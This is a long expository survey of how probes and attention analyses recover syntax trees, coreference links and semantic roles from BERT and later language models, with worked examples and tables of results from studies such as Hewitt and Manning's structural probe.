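The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. These distances are enough to reconstruct the tree, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The word "was" is one link from "chef" and four links from "store", even though "store" comes right before it.

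BERT's vectors carry information about meaning and position as well as grammar, so there is no reason to expect the plain distances between them to match the tree. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis is that one linear map, the same for every sentence, removes what is irrelevant. After this map, the squared distance between two word vectors should equal the number of links between the words:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

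Here h_i and h_j are the two vectors and B is the matrix of the map. The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by B and adds up the squares of the numbers that come out. Training adjusts only B, to minimise

Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |,

where d_T is the distance in the linguists' tree and n_s is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by n_s² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the total.

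Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but left the reason open. One possible reason is geometric. In "Janet will back the bill", the words "Janet", "will" and "bill" are each one link from "back" and two links from one another. Plain distances can't reproduce this. If two points are 2 apart and each is 1 from "back", "back" lies exactly halfway between them, and it can't lie halfway between all three pairs. Squared distances can reproduce it, because the three words can lie one unit from "back" in three perpendicular directions, which makes the squared distance between any two of them 2. The same construction works for any tree, with one perpendicular direction per link.

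Predicted distances are never exact, so the last step is to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way is to add links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. Here are the true distances for "Janet paid the bill", with invented predictions.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Predicted squared distance | Error |
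|---|---|---|---|
| Janet, paid | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| paid, bill | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| the, bill | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Janet, bill | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| paid, the | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Janet, the | 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The errors add up to 1.8. The formula counts each pair twice and divides by 16, so this sentence contributes 0.225 to the loss. To build the tree, we link "the" and "bill" (0.8), then "Janet" and "paid" (1.1), then "paid" and "the" (1.3). All four words are connected at that point, so the true link between "paid" and "bill" (1.5) is left out. The score is the share of true links recovered, here two out of three, or 67%. This tree joins each word to the next, so on this sentence the probe does no better than a rule that ignores the words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows trees from BERT-large with the same mistake, attaching "the" to a verb, which an ordinary parser would never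 do.

The score does not reflect the direction of the links. To recover direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe in which the squared length of a word's mapped vector approximates its depth, the number of links between it and the root. "Paid" has depth 0, "Janet" and "bill" have depth 1, and "the" has depth 2. In each linked pair, the deeper word depends on the other.

### Scores, layers and dimensions

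Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true distances over all pairs of words.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correlation | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| ELMo, layer 0 averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
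| ELMo, layer 0 with an untrained network on top | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

ELMo's layer 0 contains no information about word order, and the probe could not build useful trees from it. So the probe does not simply learn to parse from the words themselves. The strongest baseline is the untrained network, which ELMo beats by 17.2 points and BERT-large by 22.7. The comparison with BERT is less direct because the untrained network was an LSTM like ELMo's, not a transformer.

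The best layers were a little above the middle of each model. Later results have been mostly similar. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on grammar in transformers, and the 56 probing studies that reported a best location most often named the middle layers. However, short and long links emerge at different layers. According to *Derivational Probing* (2025), small structures such as subject noun phrases emerge in BERT's lower layers, and higher layers gradually join them into a structure around the main verb. Some grammar therefore does appear in stages, but the stages are ordered by the size of the structure, and the traditional pipeline treats them all as a single step.

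Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions in the mapped vectors by giving B fewer rows. In ELMo and both sizes of BERT, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, which leaves most of the original 768 or 1,024 free for other information. An exact fit needs one direction per link, so 64 dimensions are enough for a sentence of up to 65 words.

Hewitt and Manning kept their probe simple because they wanted to test one strict claim about the geometry of the vectors. They acknowledge that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better, and *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) drops the restriction to linear maps.

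### Nonsense sentences

A probe might score well without relying on grammar. "Paid" and "bill" often occur together, and a probe could link them for that reason alone. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with "Jabberwocky" sentences, which are named after Lewis Carroll's poem and have normal grammar but almost no meaning. They took English sentences with known trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had the right endings. "The dogs were chasing the cat" might become "The plonds were spreaking the drim". The tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on grammar should do equally well on both versions.

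They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They scored the structural probe by the correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe learns distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the true tree, even if the distances themselves are wrong, and they scored it by how many links it got right.

Both probes did worse on nonsense with every model. The perceptron probe lost 15.4 points on average, but the share of links it recovered with BERT was still 20.4 points above that of the best baseline, which combined static word vectors with position vectors. The structural probe's results were much weaker. One of its baselines ignored the words and chose the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's correlation was 0.078 above this baseline on ordinary sentences but only 0.037 above it on nonsense, 53% less.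 RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from joining each word to the next.

So the probes do use meaning to some extent, and how much grammar remains without it depends heavily on the probe and the score. Maudslay and Cotterell also explain why baselines that ignore words do so well. Five words can form only 125 trees if links have no direction or label, and some are far more common than others. With directions and the 36 labels they counted in Universal Dependencies, there are over a billion possible trees.

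They drew no conclusion about how much grammar BERT has learned. They argue that a fair test would also train the probe on nonsense, and they had too few invented words for that. BERT also never saw these words in pre-training and has to split most of them into unfamiliar combinations of pieces, so their vectors may differ from those of ordinary words in ways unrelated to the loss of meaning.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided this problem by replacing each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with another real word that occurs elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its parent and the same kinds of dependents. For example, they could replace a verb that has an object only with another verb that takes one. Rules for each language then fixed details, such as changing "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaced "apple".

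Their probe, DepProbe, uses one linear map for distances and another to label each word's relation to its parent, which together give a directed tree. They trained it on ordinary sentences with multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right. The table gives the percentage of words whose parent the probe identified correctly, and how many percentage points this fell on nonsense sentences.

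| Language | BERT, ordinary | BERT, drop | mGPT, ordinary | mGPT, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |

With BERT, the English probe kept 95% of its score. Some of the loss may be due to faulty grammar rather than missing meaning, because human raters judged only 78% of the English nonsense sentences grammatical. Probes on all the trained models also scored far above those on layer 0 and above those on versions of BERT with random weights. Arps and colleagues think mGPT lost more because its vector for a word contains no information about later words, where the parent may be.

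The two experiments used different models, probes and scores, so we cannot subtract 3.8 from 15.4 and attribute the difference to unfamiliar words. But the second experiment is the better test of word associations, because it breaks them while keeping the vocabulary normal. It indicates that these associations account for only a small part of what the probe recovers from BERT.

### Which links the probe misses

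A single score combines easy links with hard ones. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, therefore scored the structural probe separately on 42 types of link. With BERT-base, it did very well on links such as that between "was" and "paid" in "the bill was paid". It did worst on links between clauses, such as that between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The test data contained about as many links of one type as of the other, so rarity does not explain the difference.

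Two properties explained most of the variation in accuracy between types. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance between the linked words. It was also lower for types with more varied parent words, even after allowing for distance. Together with the spread of the distances, these properties accounted for 74% of the variation. The same pattern held in four other models, but not in the RoBERTa model that Sinha and colleagues trained on shuffled sentences.

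Vigneaux and colleagues think the effect of varied parents shows a limit on how abstract the geometry is. A grammatical rule applies equally to every verb, but the geometry fits some relations better because they involve a narrow range of similar words. This qualifies the result on nonsense sentences, because the probe's accuracy still depends on which words a relation usually involves, even though it may not need "paid" and "bill" to make sense together.

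Nearby nouns can also cause the probe to make errors. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* showed four sentences with increasing numbers of nouns between subject and verb, and the probe kept subject and verb close in all of them. But *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this more systematically and found that a noun directly before the verb, like "bank" in "the letters from the bank are late", could be enough to produce a wrong tree. These errors may come partly from the probe's training data, where most links join adjacent words. The probe's restriction to linear maps may also contribute, if the models encode grammar in a curved region of the space.

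### How the choice of grammar changes the result

Linguists draw parse trees in different ways. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly and attaches words like "has" and "from" to them. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and links it directly to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) instead makes "has" the root and puts "from" between "chased" and "room". Hewitt and Manning hoped that using distances without directions would make such choices matter less.

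The choice of annotation scheme affects how well probes recover parse trees. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on multilingual BERT in 13 languages, using both Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). They combined the distance and depth probes to get directed trees. On average, the probes identified the correct parent 3 percentage points more often for UD than for SUD at layer 7, and 4 points more often with a learned mixture of layers. UD's lead exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but in some layers the probes did better on SUD for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

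The shape of the trees explains much of UD's lead. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.9 links from the root to the deepest word, compared with 4.2 for UD. In Japanese, which has many function words, the height rises from 4.4 to 8.2, but in Turkish it rises only from 3.0 to 3.4. Across the languages, the increase in height correlated with UD's lead at 0.82. Full parsers built on a fine-tuned BERT scored 89.9 on UD and 89.6 on SUD, an insignificant difference, so SUD is not harder to learn in general.

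Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors fit UD better. But the gap could also arise because taller trees have longer paths, which a distance probe has trouble with in any scheme. The correlation with height makes these explanations hard to tell apart. In either case, a score of 80% measures agreement with one theory of grammar, using one kind of probe.

Vectors can also contain grammatical information that the chosen scheme leaves out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on UD trees using 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion weights. They compared three kinds of question: "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In UD, the eater is one link from "eat" or "ate" in all three. But at most layers of every model, the probes predicted a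 longer distance for "expect" than for "see", and a shorter distance for "think" than for "see". The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, but not the shorter one, because "he" and "ate" are adjacent just as "him" and "eat" are.

The shorter distance might merely reflect agreement between "he" and "ate". To rule this out, Chen and Chin left the sentence unchanged and replaced only the model's internal vector for "expect" with one for a verb like "think", and vice versa. If clause structure matters, the first swap should bring the eater and the verb closer together and move "what" away from the eater, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All of these changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models. Chen and Chin offer phase theory, in which grammar builds a sentence in units that close once complete, as one possible explanation. Their models are much larger than BERT and trained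 differently, so the result shows what a UD probe can miss, but not that BERT makes the same distinction.

### What the geometry implies about parsing

The structural probe gives good evidence that a fixed linear map can recover much of a sentence's tree from BERT's middle layers. Graichen and colleagues classified the outcomes of 147 studies that used probes and found that 85% also reported recovering grammatical information, although researchers are more likely to publish such successes than failures.

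Recovering these distances from BERT's vectors does not show that BERT uses them to parse sentences. Researchers find B by training on linguists' trees, and BERT itself never applies that matrix. BERT could still compute something similar. The squared distance expands to ‖Bh_i‖² + ‖Bh_j‖² − 2(Bh_i)·(Bh_j), and the last term contains a dot product of two mapped vectors, much like the one an attention head computes from queries and keys. Some heads do link grammatically related words, but Vigneaux and colleagues point out that nobody has yet proved that a model uses the structure the probe detects. Tree scores also do not reliably predict how well a model handles minimal pairs.

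Even a perfect tree at layer 7 would not show the steps that led to it. Comparing layers gives some idea of their order. *Derivational Probing* found that the layer at which the whole-sentence structure formed was closely related to how well BERT handled subject-verb agreement. This connects the trees to BERT's performance more directly than a single accuracy score can, but it is still a correlation.

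## Coreference in attention heads and layers

Because attention moves information between words, its weights may show which words BERT links. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested this on all 144 heads of BERT-base. They found heads that each pick out one grammatical relation, and another that often links an expression to its antecedent, an earlier expression that refers to the same thing.

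### Reading a head as a predictor

For each word, Clark and colleagues take the word to which a head gives the largest weight as the head's prediction. For example, if a head's weights from "the" in "Janet paid the bill" are 0.05 to "Janet", 0.15 to "paid" and 0.70 to "bill", its prediction is "bill". The prediction counts as correct if the linguists' syntax tree links the two words. When BERT splits a word into pieces, the researchers add up the weights to its pieces and average the weights from its pieces. The method involves no training, so the head cannot learn the task from labelled examples, as a probe can.

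The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best head for each relation. The baseline always picks the word at whichever fixed distance works best, such as the next word.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | "the" to "bill" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object to its verb | "bill" to "paid" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | "was" to "paid" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
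| Preposition to its object | "from" to "bank" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "phone" to "bill" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to its verb | "Janet" to "paid" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some of these heads are far better than the baseline, but the one for nouns that modify nouns might simply attend to the next word. No head does well on all relations. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found the same in BERT-large. Its best head for objects was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the best head in an untrained network. But when they built whole trees from single heads and supplied the correct root, the results were still only slightly better than joining each word to the next.

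Clark and colleagues therefore trained a parser that combines the heads. It gives word i a probability of being the parent of word j in proportion to

exp(Σ_k (w_k α^k_ij + u_k α^k_ji)),

where α^k_ij is the weight that head k puts on word j when updating word i, and w_k and u_k are learned. This parser found the right parent for 61% of words. The score rose to 77% when w_k and u_k could depend on the GloVe vectors of the two words, so that the parser could rely on the determiner head for "the" and "bill", for example. A parser with GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, scored 58%. Attention from a network with random weights above layer 0 gave only 30%. The heads together therefore hold much more grammar than any one of them, although part of the 77% comes from the word vectors and the parser's own training.

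### The coreference head

Clark and colleagues tested BERT's attention heads for coreference on CoNLL-2012, a collection of news, conversation and other English text annotated for coreference. For each expression that has an antecedent, they checked whether a head attended most from the expression's main word to the main word of any of its antecedents. Head 4 in layer 5 performed best.

| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other noun phrases |
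|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT's best head | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rule-based system looks first for an identical phrase, then for the same main word, then for an expression that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally takes the nearest remaining candidate. The attention head scores 4 points below this system overall and 6 below it on pronouns, although Rogers and colleagues describe the two as on a par. The head's clearest success is on noun phrases that are neither names nor pronouns, where it beats word matching by 18 points. Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms.

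Any antecedent counts as correct, which makes the pronoun score harder to interpret. If a passage contains "Janet", "she" and "she" again, a head can get the last one right by attending to the earlier "she", without linking either pronoun to "Janet". This is presumably how word matching gets 47% of pronouns right. The test is also easier than full coreference resolution, because a complete system must also find the expressions and decide which of them have an antecedent. Clark and colleagues also cut the texts to 128 word pieces, which removes the most distant antecedents.

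Edge probing placed coreference late in the network, but this head is in layer 5. The head calculates its attention weights from the output of layer 4, so those vectors must already contain enough information to match many expressions with their antecedents. Tenney, Das and Pavlick's distinction between easy and hard examples would reconcile the two results.

### Two kinds of pronoun

In "Janet thanked the senators after she won the vote", grammatical number is enough to identify the antecedent. The nearest earlier expression is "the senators", but it is plural, so "she" must be Janet. The rule-based system gets this right at its third step. An attention head could do the same by matching vectors that encode "singular" and "feminine", without any information about what winning a vote involves.

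To resolve "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", a reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container. Number and gender do not help because the trophy and the suitcase are both single objects, so the rule-based system falls back on the nearer one and wrongly picks the suitcase. That choice would be correct if "large" were "small".

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that any other clue points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. A system that always picks the candidate nearest the pronoun therefore scores exactly 50% on complete pairs.

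Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, used BERT-base's attention to choose which of two candidates a pronoun refers to, without further training. In each head, they kept the pronoun's attention to whichever candidate received more and set the other to zero. They then added up the remaining attention to each candidate across all heads and chose the one with the higher total. This method was 60.3% accurate on 273 Winograd sentences. With so few sentences, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the score is probably better than guessing, but not by much. Accuracy was 68.3% on 60 easier pronoun questions. *It's All in the Heads* (2021) reports considerably better results from a related method that uses labelled examples to learn from the heads.

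An average over ordinary text can hide this weakness. If number, gender and word matching were enough to resolve 90% of the pronouns in a collection, a system that used them and guessed between two candidates for the rest would score 95%. BERT's head scores 64% on pronouns, which is lower than simple rules score, so this result is no evidence that the head uses knowledge of the world.

Even a high score on Winograd schemas is weaker evidence of common sense than their inventors expected. By November 2019, a fine-tuned language model had reached 90.1% on the same 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the challenge's creators, concluded that solving the schemas does not show a general ability to reason with common sense. One reason is that good schemas are hard to write. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is a flawed schema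 because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a model can answer from that association alone.

### Reflexives and agreement

Grammar limits what a reflexive such as "himself" can refer to. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", it has to be the lord, although the prince is nearer and also male. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, measured how BERT-base divides its attention in such sentences. For each layer, they averaged the attention from "himself" to each noun phrase over all 12 heads, and calculated a confusion score:

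−log₂(attention to the correct noun phrase / attention to all the candidates).

The score is 0 if all of this attention goes to the correct noun phrase. An even split gives 1 for two candidates and about 1.58 for three. Verbs and their subjects were scored the same way, and the scores were averaged over the layers.

| Sentence | Confusion | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 | 1 |
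| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 | 1 |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 | 1 |
| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself | 0.99 | 1 |
| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort himself | 0.89 | 1 |

All the scores are close to what an even split of attention would give. A score of 0.89 means about 54% of the attention goes to the lord. Still, the small differences go in the expected direction. A noun of the wrong number or gender distracts less than a matching one, and for verbs, a noun inside a relative clause distracts less than one after a preposition. Confusion also tends to decrease in higher layers.

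Averaging over heads may explain why these results look so much weaker than those of Clark and colleagues. If one head in a layer puts 90% of its attention on the right noun phrase and the other eleven split theirs evenly, the average is about 53%, which gives a confusion score of 0.91. A layer's average can be nearly even when one of its heads is very accurate, though Lin and colleagues did not test whether there is such a head for reflexives.

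The vectors contained clearer evidence of sentence structure. Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to find the main auxiliary verb in sentences such as "the cat will sleep", where the main auxiliary is also the first. They tested it on sentences such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", where a classifier that had learned to pick the first auxiliary would choose "can". At layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base, the classifier almost always chose "will". A similar classifier for subjects did well on "the queen bee can sting" but badly on "the queen's bee can sting", possibly because "'s" can also be short for "is".

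### Fine-tuning BERT for coreference

In *BERT for Coreference Resolution* (2019), Joshi, Levy and colleagues built a complete system that finds expressions and groups those that refer to the same thing. They replaced the encoder in an existing ELMo-based system with BERT and fine-tuned all the layers. On OntoNotes, the collection behind CoNLL-2012, the F1 score rose from 73.0 with ELMo to 73.9 with BERT-base and 76.9 with BERT-large. The gains were much larger on GAP, a set of short Wikipedia passages with ambiguous pronouns, where the corresponding scores were 73.5, 82.8 and 85.0.

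Text length is one likely reason for the difference. A GAP passage fits within BERT's limit of 512 word pieces, but many OntoNotes documents do not, so Joshi and colleagues split them into segments that BERT processed separately. BERT-large scored 84.5 on documents of up to 128 word pieces and 72.8 on those of more than 1,152. Overlapping the segments did not help, and segments of 512 pieces gave worse results than segments of 384. The coreference head's score of 65% comes from texts of at most 128 pieces, the length at which the fine-tuned system also did best.

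Joshi and colleagues sorted the errors in 15 documents by hand and counted 93 for BERT-base and 74 for BERT-large. The larger model was better at distinguishing related things, such as an "Ocean Theater" and a "Marine Life Center" in the same park. Errors fell less on paraphrases, such as "the Royals" for Prince Charles and Camilla (from 14 to 12), and on conversations (from 18 to 16). In a conversation, one speaker's "my mother" may be another's "her mother", so the system has to track who is talking.

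High scores may also depend on particular names. Replacing "Janet" with "Maria" should not change whom "she" refers to, but Rogers and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which replacing names changed 85% of BERT's coreference predictions.

### Whether attention explains a decision

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against treating attention as an explanation of a model's output, such as taking a head that attends from "she" to "Janet" to explain how BERT resolves the pronoun. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with a single layer of attention on top. On film reviews, the attention weights correlated only weakly with how much each word affected the prediction (Kendall's τ of about 0.37). They could often replace the weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. In one negative review, the original network attended most to "waste", but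 attending to "was" instead gave the same result.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that a network learns its attention together with its other weights, so replacing the attention by hand creates a combination that training never produced. To test whether the learned attention was useful elsewhere, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave it to a simpler model that read each word on its own. On film reviews, this model scored 90.5 F1 with the original attention, 86.3 with equal weights and 70.0 with attention from a network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The original attention therefore contained information about which words mattered. In their view, attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

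In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people to test whether attention maps help them trust and rely on a model appropriately. They concluded that the maps do not work as explanations, even on tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance. This finding is about users and has little bearing on what a head has learned.

Clark and colleagues want to know what information BERT has learned, so they consider a head that tracks a grammatical relation an important finding even if BERT does not always use that head for a later task. The accuracy of the coreference head supports the claim that BERT has learned information about coreference, but not the stronger claim that BERT uses the head to resolve pronouns.

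Clark and colleagues' results also show that a large weight may have little effect. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to the marker that ends each text. They estimated that changing this attention slightly would change BERT's word predictions very little. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when its function does not apply, for example when the object head processes a word that is not a noun. A large weight on a short value vector also adds little to a head's output.

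### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence on coreference inside language models is thin. A review by Graichen and colleagues found that coreference and reflexives had received very little attention, and that only 19% of studies of grammar changed anything inside the model to test its effect. Two studies from 2026 make such changes to study pronouns, but in models that process text from left to right.

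In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) gave Qwen3, a family of text-generating models, sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a likely next word. They then replaced the output of individual heads with the output those heads produce when the sentence has "Mary and her bike" instead, which makes "them" unlikely. In the version with 1.7 billion weights, two heads in layer 23 had the strongest effect on the choice of pronoun, and they attended to the people the pronoun would refer to. A head in layer 13 linked "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary", much like the head in BERT, and accounted for about 25% of the effect. Dang and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2, but they tested only pairs joined in one phrase and are not sure these heads deal only with coreference.

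*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by adding a second person. A technician uses "they", a customer uses "she", and the model has to choose the pronoun when the technician is mentioned again. People almost never get this wrong. The researchers compared three influences on the choices of ten models: the pronoun the text gives the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype that technicians are men. A simple formula that combined all three closely matched the models' choices. Leaving out the technician's own pronoun hardly changed the match and sometimes improved it, while leaving out both of the other influences usually worsened it most.

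Trinley and colleagues also switched off heads that carried the link between a person and a pronoun. In a model with 1 billion weights, switching off 11 of these heads cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing the same lowered accuracy by only 4 points, no more than switching off random heads. Some models therefore depend on a few heads for this link, while others seem to spread it across more heads. Encoders like BERT make different errors on this kind of test, so they may resolve pronouns differently.

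## Semantic roles and word meaning across layers

Tenney, Das and Pavlick located semantic roles in later layers of BERT than grammar, but they used role labels from PropBank, a scheme that stays close to grammar. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) tested whether using other role labels for the same sentences would locate semantic roles in the same layers.

### One sentence under three schemes

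Linguists have never agreed on a single list of semantic roles. Three widely used schemes label the participants in "Janet bought a car from Mary" as follows.

| Participant | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet | Arg0 | Agent | Buyer |
| a car | Arg1 | Theme | Goods |
| Mary | Arg2 | Source | Seller |

PropBank uses the same few numbered roles for every verb. Arg0 is usually the participant that acts and Arg1 the one acted on, while the higher numbers mean different things for different verbs. VerbNet groups verbs that behave alike grammatically and has about 30 named roles with fixed definitions. FrameNet groups verbs by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and each frame has its own roles.

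In "Mary sold Janet a car", Mary is Arg0 in PropBank, Agent in VerbNet and Seller in FrameNet. A probe can therefore predict many PropBank labels from grammar, because the subject of an active verb is usually Arg0. To predict "Seller", it also needs information that the verb describes a sale.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych used multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers like BERT-base. An existing mapping between the schemes gave them all three sets of labels for the same 11,300 English sentences, with 5 PropBank roles, 23 VerbNet roles and 189 FrameNet roles. Their probe, a linear classifier, received one vector for the verb and one for the participant. Each vector had its own mixing weights, so they could see which layers supplied information about the verb and which about the participant.

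### How the layers change with the labels

The table gives the centre of gravity of the mixing weights for several probes, in English and in a smaller German collection.

| Probe | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary form of a word | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Part of speech | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Dependency relation, parent word | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| PropBank role, verb | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| VerbNet role, verb | 4.28 | 5.24 |
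| FrameNet role, verb | 4.36 | 5.13 |
| PropBank role, participant | 6.11 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet role, participant | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet role, participant | 6.16 | 5.75 |

In English, the choice of scheme has almost no effect on which layers the probe uses for the participant, but it clearly affects which layers it uses for the verb. With PropBank, the probe uses the verb's vectors from about the same layers as a grammar probe. With VerbNet and FrameNet, the verb's centre of gravity is more than a layer lower, below even that for part of speech. Kuznetsov and Gurevych think this is because roles in both schemes depend on the verb's class or frame, so predicting them requires information about the verb's sense, which the lower layers already contain.

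Kuznetsov and Gurevych also compared whole sets of mixing weights, treating each set as a probability distribution. The weights for VerbNet and FrameNet verbs were most like those for recognising a word, while the weights for participants were most like those for part of speech and dependency relations. Traditional role-labelling programs also identified the verb's sense before labelling its participants, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych see a small pipeline within this one task.

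It is hard to say which layer holds semantic roles, because the whole task falls at or above the level of grammar in PropBank, but half of it falls below that level in FrameNet.

The German results show that the name of an annotation scheme is not enough to predict which layers a probe uses. German PropBank verbs show a layer pattern like that of VerbNet and FrameNet verbs, probably because researchers converted the German labels from FrameNet annotations. The numbered roles are consistent within each frame, so the probe benefits from grouping verbs by meaning. German probes tended to use somewhat higher layers in general, but no other task showed a comparable difference between the languages, so word order and case endings are unlikely to explain the PropBank result.

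The differences are small, however. Equal weights on all layers would give a centre of gravity close to 6, so the participant values may reflect fairly even weights rather than a concentration in the middle layers. Kuznetsov and Gurevych also report only one value per probe, without the spread between training runs, which Niu and colleagues later found to be large for some tasks.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also tested proto-roles, using a separate probe for each of eleven properties. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had used one probe for all the properties and could not place them in particular layers. The separate probes gave very uneven results, explaining 83% of the variation in human ratings of whether a participant was sentient and 75% for whether it acted on purpose, but only 11% for whether the event destroyed it. The properties typical of agents were generally the easiest to predict. On the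 participant's side, most of them also drew on the same layers as grammar, and these are mostly properties that subjects tend to have. Some of what looks like information about meaning may therefore be information about which word is the subject.

All these probes are given the verb and participant to label. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used a harder test in which the model must find the participant. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", it must mark "the dog". They pre-trained small left-to-right models on Wikipedia text, froze the transformer layers and trained only the word vectors and a linear output. The largest model scored 44.7 F1, compared with 26.1 when the frozen layers had random weights and 65.8 after full fine-tuning. Pre-training alone therefore supplied a little under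 half of the gain from random weights to full fine-tuning. These models were smaller than BERT, but the result suggests that labelling a participant's role is much easier than finding the participant in the sentence.

### Comparing grammar and meaning with one measure

A role probe examines one verb and one participant at a time. *Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021) measured how much information BERT's vectors contain about a graph of a whole sentence's meaning, and compared this with how much they contain about the sentence's dependency tree.

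Researchers have used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which links the concepts in a sentence and leaves out articles, tense and plural endings. In "Janet wants to leave", Janet does both the wanting and the leaving. AMR can link her to both verbs, while a dependency tree gives her only one parent, "wants".

The method starts by turning each graph into vectors. A program takes random walks along the links and learns a vector for each word, so that words close together in the graph get similar vectors. A small neural network then estimates the mutual information between these graph vectors and BERT's vectors. The raw estimates for trees and AMR graphs are not comparable, because one type of graph may contain more information than the other. Hou and Sachan therefore rescale them:

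score = (I(X; Z) − I(R; Z)) / (I(Z; Z) − I(R; Z)),

where I is the estimated mutual information, X stands for BERT's vectors, Z for the graph vectors and R for random vectors. Suppose the estimate is 0 for random vectors, 8 for the graph vectors compared with a slightly noisy copy of themselves, and 6 for BERT. The score is then 0.75, meaning that BERT's vectors contain about three quarters of the information in the graph vectors.

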